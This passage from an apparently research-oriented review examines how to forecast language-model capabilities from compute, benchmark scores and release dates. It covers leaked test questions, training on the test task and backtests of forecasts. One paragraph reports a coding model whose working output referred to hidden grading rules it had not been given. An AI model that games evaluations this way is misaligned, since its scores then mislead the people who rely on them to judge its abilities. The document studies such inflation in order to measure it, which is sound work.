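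The figure of 29 depends on how the researchers measured uncertainty. The usual formula for the standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), but they replaced n with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. A test of 400 questions then counts as if it had 20, which makes it much harder to tell models apart. Using the full number of questions left the ranking of benchmarks nearly the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The saturation rating can also be high when models cluster at a low score rather than near the ceiling.

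When a benchmark saturates, compute should get more weight in the forecast, as in the first row of the table. But the benefit may still be small at the frontier. If the leading models' compute has a variance of 0.1, even a weight of 0.90 removes just 8% of the error variance.

Saturated scores are also a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* includes an analysis of an old public leaderboard with six benchmarks. By the third of four periods, scores on all six had stopped improving, and on five of them extra compute brought little or no gain in the best scores. A forecaster who fitted a regression to those scores might conclude that compute no longer mattered, when the tests had become too easy or, as the researchers suggest, contaminated by leaked questions.

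An evaluator can often learn more from how a model solved the easy tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this with past model releases in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers kept only tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved, and only transcripts in which the new model also succeeded. The scores could therefore not distinguish the models, and the best score-based forecast gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. When a language model compared the new transcripts with those of earlier models, the squared error was 5.3 times smaller, averaged over 16 new models.

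The cybersecurity forecasts relied on details that evaluators may not have, because developers of closed models often withhold the models' written reasoning. Hiding that reasoning raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding the models' use of tools raised it to 0.79. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, and in mathematics and science it failed to beat the simple average in four of ten tests on past periods. None of the study's methods used compute, so it remains unclear whether compute would improve a forecast based on transcripts.

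### Missing scores

A forecast for a model with no scores has to rest on inputs, but a very small number of scores may be enough to remove that need. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary scaling laws with a method borrowed from recommendation systems, which predicts a model's result on one task from results across many models and tasks. The scaling laws had the smaller squared error for large models with no scores, but the other method did better once it had two scores for each model.

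Their study also directly tested whether adding other facts to known scores improves predictions. They collected results for 72 models on 29 tasks, with 44% of the combinations missing, and withheld some of the known scores. Using only the remaining scores, their best method predicted the withheld ones with a mean squared error of 0.0158, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. Adding facts about the models and tasks lowered the error by 21%, to 0.0125. Using the facts alone gave an error of 0.0175.

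This is a larger benefit than Zhu found, perhaps partly because so many scores were missing. But the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale, because the facts included each model's family, batch size and the length of text it could handle, as well as its parameters and training data, and some described the tasks instead of the models. The researchers also withheld individual scores instead of whole models, and they entered missing facts as zeros, so an undisclosed value could itself have helped identify the developer.

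Zeng and Papailiopoulos used more recent models to test how well scores alone can predict other scores. Their table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of its cells are filled. Their method, BenchPress, gives each model and each benchmark an overall level, then adds two factors that capture which models do unusually well on which benchmarks. When they hid half of a model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

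They also simulated the release of each of 27 models by fitting the method only to models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the method's error, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. The researchers' search for the most informative benchmarks to run sometimes picked two editions of the same mathematics contest. They explain that the second edition averages out noise, as in the example of ten benchmarks, but adds no new kind of information.

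The study also reports that model size had no detectable relationship with prediction error (p = 0.10 or 0.26, depending on how the researchers measured error). The researchers tested whether larger models are easier to predict, but did not check whether adding size to the forecast reduced the error, so the result does not show that size adds nothing to the scores. Size could improve the forecasts for small and large models equally, in which case it would help without being related to the error. Only 25 of the models had a published size, so with the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01, only a correlation above about 0.5 would have counted as significant. Zeng and Papailiopoulos leave adding size and training data to future work, and suggest that such facts could help most with unusual models that resemble no others in the table.

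Another of their tests suggests that scores omit useful information. They asked GPT-5.5 to predict a model's missing score from the results of the five most similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 when they were visible. The names may have let GPT-5.5 draw on what it had learned about each model's size and training. But it may just have remembered published scores, which wouldn't help it predict the scores of a new model.

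### Room for improvement through later training

Even a perfect test of today's model can be a poor guide to what the model will do after more training. Developers usually pre-train a base model on a large amount of text, which takes most of the compute, and then post-train it to follow instructions, reason or do particular tasks. Anyone with enough resources can post-train an open-weight model further after its release.

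Suppose post-training adds 0.5 × C to a model's capability because larger models gain more from it. In the example with all variances at 1, compute's weight in a forecast of capability after post-training rises from 0.5 to 1, while the score's weight stays at 0.5. Even if better testing of the base model made the score error-free, compute would keep a weight of 0.5.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* has the most extensive evidence on what post-training can achieve at a given amount of pre-training compute. The researchers combined about 5,000 existing models with 2,400 that they evaluated themselves, released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models with a given amount of compute exceed. They modelled this score as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute, and penalised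 each point by which a model scored above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point by which it scored below. This pulls the curve up towards the best models.

They chose the 98th percentile instead of the record because records depend on luck and on how many people have tried. One small model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. A result like that may reflect leaked test questions or training aimed at the test.

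The estimates for models with 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated 98th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

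To test whether the curves hold over time, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and checked them on the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The mathematics curve kept rising, and the instruction-following curve also moved, but less. Most of the 2,400 newly evaluated models also fell below the curves, again with exceptions in mathematics.

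Part of this stability would appear even without compute. A single limit for all models, regardless of compute, missed the intended share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curves. The researchers' penalty shows the benefit of compute more clearly because it also counts how far each score lies from the curve. Using compute lowered this penalty by about 21% on new models.

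The researchers conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than it predicts raw base-model accuracy. Base models with more compute often scored lower than those with less, while the best scores after post-training rose with compute much more regularly. On MuSR, for example, where the comparison uses model size instead of compute, larger base models had no clear advantage, but the larger models did better after post-training. A forecaster who saw two base models with the same MuSR score would have reason to expect more from the larger one after post-training.

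The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a percentile estimated from many models varies less than the scores of individual base models. It also doesn't measure how much compute improves a forecast that already uses the base score. Measuring that would require predicting a model's score after post-training from its base score, then checking whether adding compute reduces the error on new models.

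Compute probably improves forecasts more for some skills than for others. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the limit for their compute, so there is little room for improvement to predict. In mathematics and following instructions, they start far below it. But the limit in mathematics has also risen the most, so an old curve would badly underestimate what a small model can now do. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th percentile on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%.

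Compute may also be a poor predictor of specialised skills. When the researchers reduced the six benchmarks to three components, only the first, which resembles general ability, clearly rose with compute. If a dangerous capability depends on an unusual skill, testing that skill directly is likely to be more informative than knowing the compute. Pre-training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model, which can raise its performance without further training.

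These percentiles describe models after good post-training, so a forecaster who adds a further allowance for post-training would count its effect twice.

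## What changes when models have been trained for the tests?

So far, we have assumed that the errors in a benchmark score are random. But developers can raise a score, deliberately or by accident, without improving the ability that a forecaster wants to measure. This error differs between developers and has grown over time, so it affects how much weight forecasters should give compute and release date alongside the score.

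### Leaked questions and practice

A leak occurs when a benchmark's questions enter the training data, so that a model can recall the answers instead of working them out. *Training on the test task* means using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks to train a model, without training on the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), and they do not consider the practice cheating. For example, the developer of Qwen 1.5 included instruction data in pre-training, and the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training text to look like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by testing which mixes led to better benchmark results, which can favour test-like text even if nobody intends to add it.

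*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a clear example of a leak. The researchers showed base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Across all its outputs on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the problems with their reference solutions. One copy included a typo from the original.

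New questions in the same format can expose a leak, but they do little about training on the test task, because the practice helps with the new questions too. Whether that practice makes a score misleading depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't help a model attack a network, but training on hacking exercises may improve both its score on hacking challenges and its real attack skill. Here, *test-specific training* means leaks or practice that raise the score but not the dangerous capability.

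### Why compute can gain weight

Ability and test-specific training both raise a score, so the score is a collider. Among models with equal scores, those with less ability tend to have had more test-specific training.

Suppose two models both score 70, but the second used a tenth of the first's compute. The usual score is 70 for the first model's compute and 60 for the second's. The second model's extra 10 points could come from a better recipe, which raised its ability, or from test-specific training. If these two effects vary equally between developers, the best guess is that each contributed 5 points. The forecaster should then estimate ability at 70 points for the first model and 65 for the second. The forecast should therefore give compute a positive weight alongside the score, in this case 5 points for every tenfold increase.

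This is the same as the earlier result for noisy scores, except that the error comes from test-specific training instead of chance. Averaging more benchmarks reduces random error, but the error from training remains if the developer prepared the model for all of them. Rerunning the same test doesn't reveal it.

The weight on compute can also be negative. It was −1 in the earlier training-recipe example, because low compute at a given score was a sign of a good recipe. In practice, low compute at that score may be a sign of either a good recipe or test-specific training. If the two have equal variance in that example, their effects cancel and the weight is zero. If test-specific training has three times the variance of recipe quality, the weight is +0.5, and if it has a third of the variance, the weight is −0.5.

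Models trained with more compute may also have had more test-specific training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow for this in their causal diagram, since a larger training set may contain more test-like material. High scores from high-compute models would then also be partly suspect, which would lower the weight on compute. A forecaster therefore can't assume the sign of the weight and has to estimate it from models whose dangerous capability has been measured.

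### Old and new models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much training on the test task affects comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all with enough published data to estimate their compute. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pre-training. The main benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. For each one, they fitted

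accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point on the log-compute scale where scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average gap between new and old models with equal compute. This gap was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap was small and not statistically significant on both benchmarks. On MMLU, the gap was −0.5 points, and it rose only to +0.5 when they chose the best learning rate for each newer model but kept the original settings for the older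 ones.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave only some of the older models the extra training, which created a gap much like the one between old and new models. The gap disappeared when all the models received further training.

The second experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by taking the answer the model rates most probable, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models had a large advantage. Making the reverse change to MMLU removed their advantage on that test. Practice with multiple-choice questions would explain this pattern, which memorised questions would not easily explain.

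The evidence for mathematics is weaker. The older models may have learned some real mathematics from hundreds of thousands of worked problems, so equal scores afterwards don't prove that the models had equal ability before. The estimates are also imprecise. A causal analysis of the same data estimated that training on the test task left 0.0 points of the GSM8K gap unexplained, with a standard error of 3.2, so a real gain of up to about 6 points is still possible.

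Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried five harder benchmarks without adapting the extra training to them. Newer models led on all five at first.

| Benchmark | Gap between new and old models after equal training | Still statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Almost zero | No |
| MuSR | Almost zero | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40% smaller | No |
| MATH Level 5 | 33% smaller | Yes |
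| MMLU-Pro | 19% smaller | Yes |

The gaps on GPQA and MuSR closed completely, although the organisers of the leaderboard that used these benchmarks had considered those two unlikely to have leaked. The remaining gap on MMLU-Pro may be partly due to its ten answer options, since most of the extra training used questions with four. When the researchers cut the options to four, the gap after training fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Some of the remaining gap on these harder tests could still reflect real progress.

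Training models equally for a test also makes their scores track compute more closely. Among the older models, a straight line on the logarithm of compute accounted for 63% of the variance in MMLU scores before the extra training and 95% after training on 64,000 examples. A forecaster who uses scores from equally trained models therefore has less reason to add compute, and would double count by giving it the same weight as with the original scores.

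The result also affects observational scaling laws. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some model families may seem to get more capability from the same compute mainly because they were trained on the test task. In their comparison, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, while the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal training on the test task, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Capability measures derived from ordinary benchmark scores may therefore partly measure how well developers prepared their models for the tests.

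### Release date as a predictor

A more recent release date predicts a higher score, but once the score is known, a more recent date may predict lower ability. Suppose the whole 7-point gap on MMLU between older and newer models comes from test-specific training, and that an older and a newer model have the same compute and the same score. Test-specific training probably raised the newer model's score more, so the same score reflects less ability. If recipe quality and the remaining differences in test-specific training vary equally, the best estimate of the newer model's ability is 3.5 points lower than the older model's.

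Newer models may also have better recipes that raise real ability. In this example, if better recipes add another 7 points, the two effects cancel and date should get no weight. If they add more, date should get a positive weight. The sign for date, like the sign for compute, depends on facts that we can't learn from the score and date alone.

Trends in benchmark scores combine gains in general capability with gains from training for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score available at each level of compute and measured how far that curve had risen since November 2023. When all the models received the same test-specific training, the rise was about one-sixth as large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses benchmark scores to estimate yearly gains from better methods, so its estimate may include some gains from test-specific training. A forecaster who applies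 such a trend to a dangerous capability assumes that the capability has improved along with the benchmark scores.

Date is also only a rough sign of how a developer trained a model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with the models divided by language instead of date. At equal compute, models trained on English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. This gap also disappeared after equal training. The two ways of dividing the models overlap, but several of the bilingual families date from before November 2023.

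The date effect could change direction again. If every developer now trains on the test task to a similar extent, date will be a weak indicator of test-specific training among current models, though it will still distort comparisons with old ones. Among the 36 instruction-tuned and chat models in the same study, the gap between new and old models was already smaller than among base models.

### The base model as a confounder

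Public leaderboards contain thousands of models, but many are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. A strong base model raises the scores of all its fine-tuned versions on many benchmarks. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a confounder and try to work out which abilities affect which.

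Researchers started with 4,576 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks and identified the base model of 3,360 of them. They compared the descendants of eight common base models and found that the main patterns in the scores were similar for five base models and clearly different for the other three. When they hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B, they could predict the hidden scores more accurately from other descendants of that base than from the whole leaderboard.

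Their causal method has three steps:

1. For the descendants of each base model, find sources of variation in the scores that are as independent of each other as possible.
2. Look for one formula, the same for every base model, that turns benchmark scores into a few capabilities. Each source should directly change only one capability and reach the others only through causal links between capabilities.
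3. Try every possible ordering of the sources and keep the one that fits best.

With a single base model, many different causal diagrams would fit the data equally well. Requiring the same formula and diagram to fit several base models rules out many of them.

The best fit used four base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) and three capabilities. Jin and colleagues infer that general ability affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. These names are interpretations of the three capabilities, which closely track scores on BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval and MATH Level 5, respectively.

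This conclusion needs strong assumptions. Benchmark scores must be weighted sums of the capabilities, with the same weights for all the base models. The causal links must be linear and run in the same direction for each base model, although their strength may vary. The sources must be nearly independent and not follow bell curves, or the first step can't identify them. Even if all these assumptions hold exactly, the method can't fully separate a later capability from the earlier ones that affect it. Jin and colleagues limit their causal conclusions to the four base models.

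Jin and colleagues' project page describes a check that added two smaller base models. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained, but the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the link from general ability is less certain.

Jin and colleagues also tested the second link directly by fine-tuning four base models on instructions from IFEval. The causal analysis did not include Gemma-2-9B.

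| Base model | IFEval, before and after | MATH Level 5, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Mathematics scores improved for both Qwen models but not for the other two models. This partly agrees with the fitted diagrams, where the link to mathematics is about twice as strong for Qwen as for Llama. Jin and colleagues suggest that some gains in mathematics after fine-tuning come from following instructions better, such as by giving answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning. A forecaster who treated such a gain as new mathematical ability would make the same mistake as one who treated a gain from training on the test task as new ability.

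Controlling for the base model makes it impossible to estimate the effect of pre-training compute, because all descendants of a base model share the same pre-training compute. The four base models have more than a thousand descendants but at most four values of pre-training compute. A regression that treats every descendant as an independent case will greatly overstate the precision of its compute coefficient.

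Jin and colleagues therefore compared different base models to study compute. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, with an adjustment for fine-tuning, accounted for 57% of the variance in BIG-Bench Hard scores. Fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points lower on average than base models with the same compute. They conclude that pre-training compute largely determines general ability, while instruction following responds more to later training. But the curve leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, and the base models also differ in data and methods, which the causal analysis had held fixed.

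### How much inflation remains in 2026

If test-specific training added 5 points to every model's score, it would not change the ranking of models or give compute any extra weight. The effect on both depends on how much the inflation varies between models, and recent evidence suggests that it varies a lot.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured leaks in four base models on 20 benchmarks, then recalculated their average scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

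| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After adjustment, ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On HumanEval, for example, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 4%, which probably greatly understates its programming skill. The method can also miss leaks, since it counts only near-exact copies. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) explains that the share of questions a model has seen and the amount its score is inflated are different quantities.

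Coding agents also do worse when familiar tasks change. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test by Lo and Lo that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder. More specific evidence comes from a second test of 63 tasks. On nine of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output as it worked referred to hidden grading rules that it had not been given, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. An automated judge made these counts from one attempt per task.

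*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extends the idea of preparing all models equally. Wang and Heckel first train each model on one solved example, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the answer it gives most often. Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reported mathematics scores 27 points higher on average than their base model. After this preparation, the average lead almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept an advantage, so some training methods seem to raise ability. As with GSM8K, the preparation may have taught the base model some mathematics.

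Lack of preparation can also make a model look weaker than it is. Wang and Heckel found that base models at first scored poorly on a test of diagnosing hospital patients, but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same kind of preparation.

Other checks have found little inflation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* used scores on one mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, to predict scores on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. If the contest questions had leaked, models released after the contest should have done better than predicted. Among 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect is still possible. The comparison also can't detect the effect of general practice on mathematics tests, which would raise both scores.

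Two developers also checked their own models and found little sign of leaks. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing questions that overlapped with the training data changed most benchmark scores by no more than 2.5 points. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compared benchmark questions with the text used in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. On two major coding benchmarks, no question shared a run of 13 words with that text. The search found all 28 passages that the researchers had planted to test it. But neither check rules out training on the test task, which can be done without copying any questions.

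## Which forecasting designs have worked best, and how can an added input be tested?

The best design depends on whether the model already has benchmark scores. Forecasts from scores have usually been more accurate than forecasts from compute, but future models have no scores yet. For those models, the most accurate of six methods in a 2025 comparison used the release date to estimate general capability, then used that estimate to predict the target. Researchers have rarely tested whether adding compute improves a forecast that already uses scores, and the study that came closest lacked size figures for many of its models.

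### Four designs

| Design | What the forecaster must know about the new model | When it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs to target | Planned or actual compute, size or data | Before or after training |
| Scores to target | Results on other benchmarks | After testing |
| Inputs to capability to target | Planned or actual compute, size or data | Before or after training |
| Inputs and scores together | Both | After testing, if the inputs are public |

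The third design has two steps. The forecaster fits one line that predicts capability from an input and another that predicts success on the target from capability:

capability = c × input + d

log-odds of success = e × capability + f

Putting the first line into the second gives

log-odds of success = (e × c) × input + (e × d + f)

The input appears only once, so no separate term can count it again. For example, if ten times the compute raises capability by 1, and each unit of capability raises the log-odds by 2, then ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 2.

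The combined formula has the same form as a direct forecast from the input, so any gain in accuracy comes from the data used to fit it. A new and expensive target may have results for only a few models, while many models have a general capability rating. The two-step design can use all of those ratings to estimate how fast capability grows. But it assumes that the input affects the target only through capability, which a direct forecast doesn't need to assume.

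Once someone tests the model, its measured capability should replace the estimate from the first step, and the inputs should keep only as much weight as the noise in the scores justifies. A joint model estimates that weight from data, but it needs results for the model in question. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out this limit in earlier methods that combine scores with facts about models and tasks.

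### Six methods tested on past models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict the best score that any model would reach at a given time or level of compute. They started from either compute or release date, which they treated as a rough measure of both growing compute and better methods. From each starting point they took three routes to the target benchmark:

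- directly
- through PC-1, the first principal component of other benchmark scores
- through Elo, a rating from the website Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers

Developers often train small models on more data than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. To adjust for this, Pimpale and colleagues first replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that should give the same training loss under a published scaling law.

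The backtest used 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the older groups. When they predicted a benchmark, they left it out of PC-1. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for the leading models, in percentage points.

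| Route to the target | From compute | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The intermediate step helped in three of the four cases. Going from compute through Elo was much worse than any other route, but there were so few leading models that a handful of unusual ones could explain that result. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 could also be due to chance. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

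A second comparison gave each method the models' actual PC-1 or Elo and tested it on all later models, not only the leading ones. PC-1 had an error of 6.8 points, Elo 8.0, compute 10.2 and release date 14.6. Release date did worst because developers release small and large models at the same time, so it is useful for predicting the score of next year's best model but not the score of a particular model.

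The data contain some odd scores, which add error to every method. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 1% on hard mathematics, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, scored 38%. The cause is more likely an error in reading the model's answers than a loss of ability.

None of the six methods used an input and a score for the same model, so the backtest can't show whether adding compute would improve a forecast based on PC-1.

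### The forecasts for early 2026

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from release date through Elo, although it came second in the backtest. They used release date because developers of leading models rarely disclose compute. They used Elo because almost all of those models have an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs.

The researchers forecast scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified (software engineering), Cybench (hacking competition tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research, where a score of 1 matches a human expert). They ran 17 models on the first two with a simple scaffold and used results from the evaluator METR for the third. They made a low forecast from the simple scaffold alone and a high forecast that included the best public results. The scaffold greatly affects scores, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet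 solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of those scores from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
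| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high. One possible reason is that the fitted curve could rise to 100%, while the models in Epoch AI's own runs had between them solved only 87% of the problems. The low forecast is harder to check, because few people still test leading models with a simple scaffold. *AI in 2025*, a review on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If a simple scaffold produced that figure, the low forecast was 20 points too low.

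On Cybench, even the high forecast was 16 points below the actual score of 82%, which comes from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 and covers 39 of the 40 tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved every task in a subset of 35, according to *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results. The subset is somewhat easier than the full set, but a model that solves all 35 needs only one of the other five to reach 90%. A model therefore probably reached 90% before the interval began.

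The RE-Bench comparison is less fair. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and on most tasks the best attempt counted. The evaluators also left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. Scores differ between sources even for the same older model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.51 in Pimpale and colleagues' data and 0.61 according to Epoch AI. Differences in measurement therefore explain some, but probably not all, of the gap between 0.73 and 1.13.

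The forecasts were too low on Cybench and probably on RE-Bench, as some of the researchers had expected. The summary on their organisation's website, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, explains that most of the data came from models that had improved mainly through pre-training. Newer models also improved by reasoning for longer before answering. Adding pre-training compute would not have solved this and would have counted past growth in compute twice. A measure of the compute models use while answering might have helped, and Pimpale and colleagues suggest it for future work.

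The three outcomes are also weak evidence about the method in general. They all come from the same moment and from a few leading models that did well on all three tests, so an unusually fast year would affect every row of the table.

### Adding detail to the inputs

Two studies tested whether a forecast from inputs improves when it uses more of them. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, split compute into parameters and tokens. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at several points during training. Each saved version tried 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems many times. The researchers then fitted two formulas to P, the share of problems that a version solved within a set number of attempts:

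−log P = E + A / C^α

−log P = E + B / N^β + G / D^γ

C is compute, N is parameters and D is tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and E can differ between the formulas. The test was to predict how well the largest model would perform at the end of its training, using versions that used less compute.

On the school problems, the formula with parameters and tokens followed the known results more closely, but it did not significantly improve the forecast for the largest model. Its error was slightly smaller when models got few attempts at each problem, but this advantage disappeared with more attempts. Both formulas became reliable only when the data included versions with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

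Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the formula with parameters and tokens turns into the compute formula when the developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens. Knowing the division therefore helps only with models that depart from the optimal one, and small departures have little effect. If β and γ are both 0.3, a model with twice the optimal number of parameters for its compute performs as if it had 13% less compute. With ten times the optimal number, it performs as if it had 77% less.

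This may explain the result. A large model saved early in training has seen few tokens for its size, so the division matters for many of the versions used in the fit. The target had about 25 tokens per parameter, which is close to common estimates of the best ratio, so its division would have added little to the forecast.

A third formula predicted P from the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution, without using compute, parameters or training data. It was about as accurate as the other two. On the school problems, its constants hardly changed even when the researchers fitted it only to versions trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But a forecaster needs the finished model to measure that probability, so this formula belongs with forecasts from scores.

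*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* has a similar example of a close fit that did not last. One method set a separate upper limit on scores for each band of compute, and another used a single S-shaped curve. In the period used for fitting, the bands missed the intended share of models by 1.7 percentage points and the curve by 1.8. In the following period, the bands missed by 2.8 points and the curve by 2.2.

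Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, predicted the benchmark scores of 92 open base models with decision trees, which can follow irregular patterns. One version used only parameter and token counts, and the other could also use facts about design and data, such as the share of code in the training data. The extra features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. The table shows four of the benchmarks, with errors in percentage points. The log-linear formula is a simpler method included for comparison.

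| Benchmark | Log-linear formula, size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens | Trees, all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lambada (completing passages) | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge, with five solved examples) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

On GSM8K and MMLU, switching from the log-linear formula to the trees cut the error by about half without any new information, a much larger gain than the extra features brought. A researcher who gave the extra features only to the trees and compared them with the log-linear formula would have credited the features with both gains.

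The features probably help somewhat less than the table suggests, because Liu and colleagues chose the ones that most reduced the error on these same 92 models. Some features also came from text that the finished models generated without a prompt, which the researchers used to infer undisclosed training data. Those features can't help forecast a model that is still being planned. The study also doesn't show how much design facts improve a forecast that already uses benchmark scores, because no version used those scores as predictors.

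The researchers also tested two patterns by training small models on data with different shares of code and web text. The results mostly matched the patterns found with the trees. This experiment is better evidence about the effects of training data than the trees are.

### Correlated predictors

Compute and scores tend to rise together, so it is hard to separate their effects in a regression that includes both. If the correlation between two predictors is r, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With r = 0.9, this is about 2.3. Making up for the lost precision would take about five times as many models.

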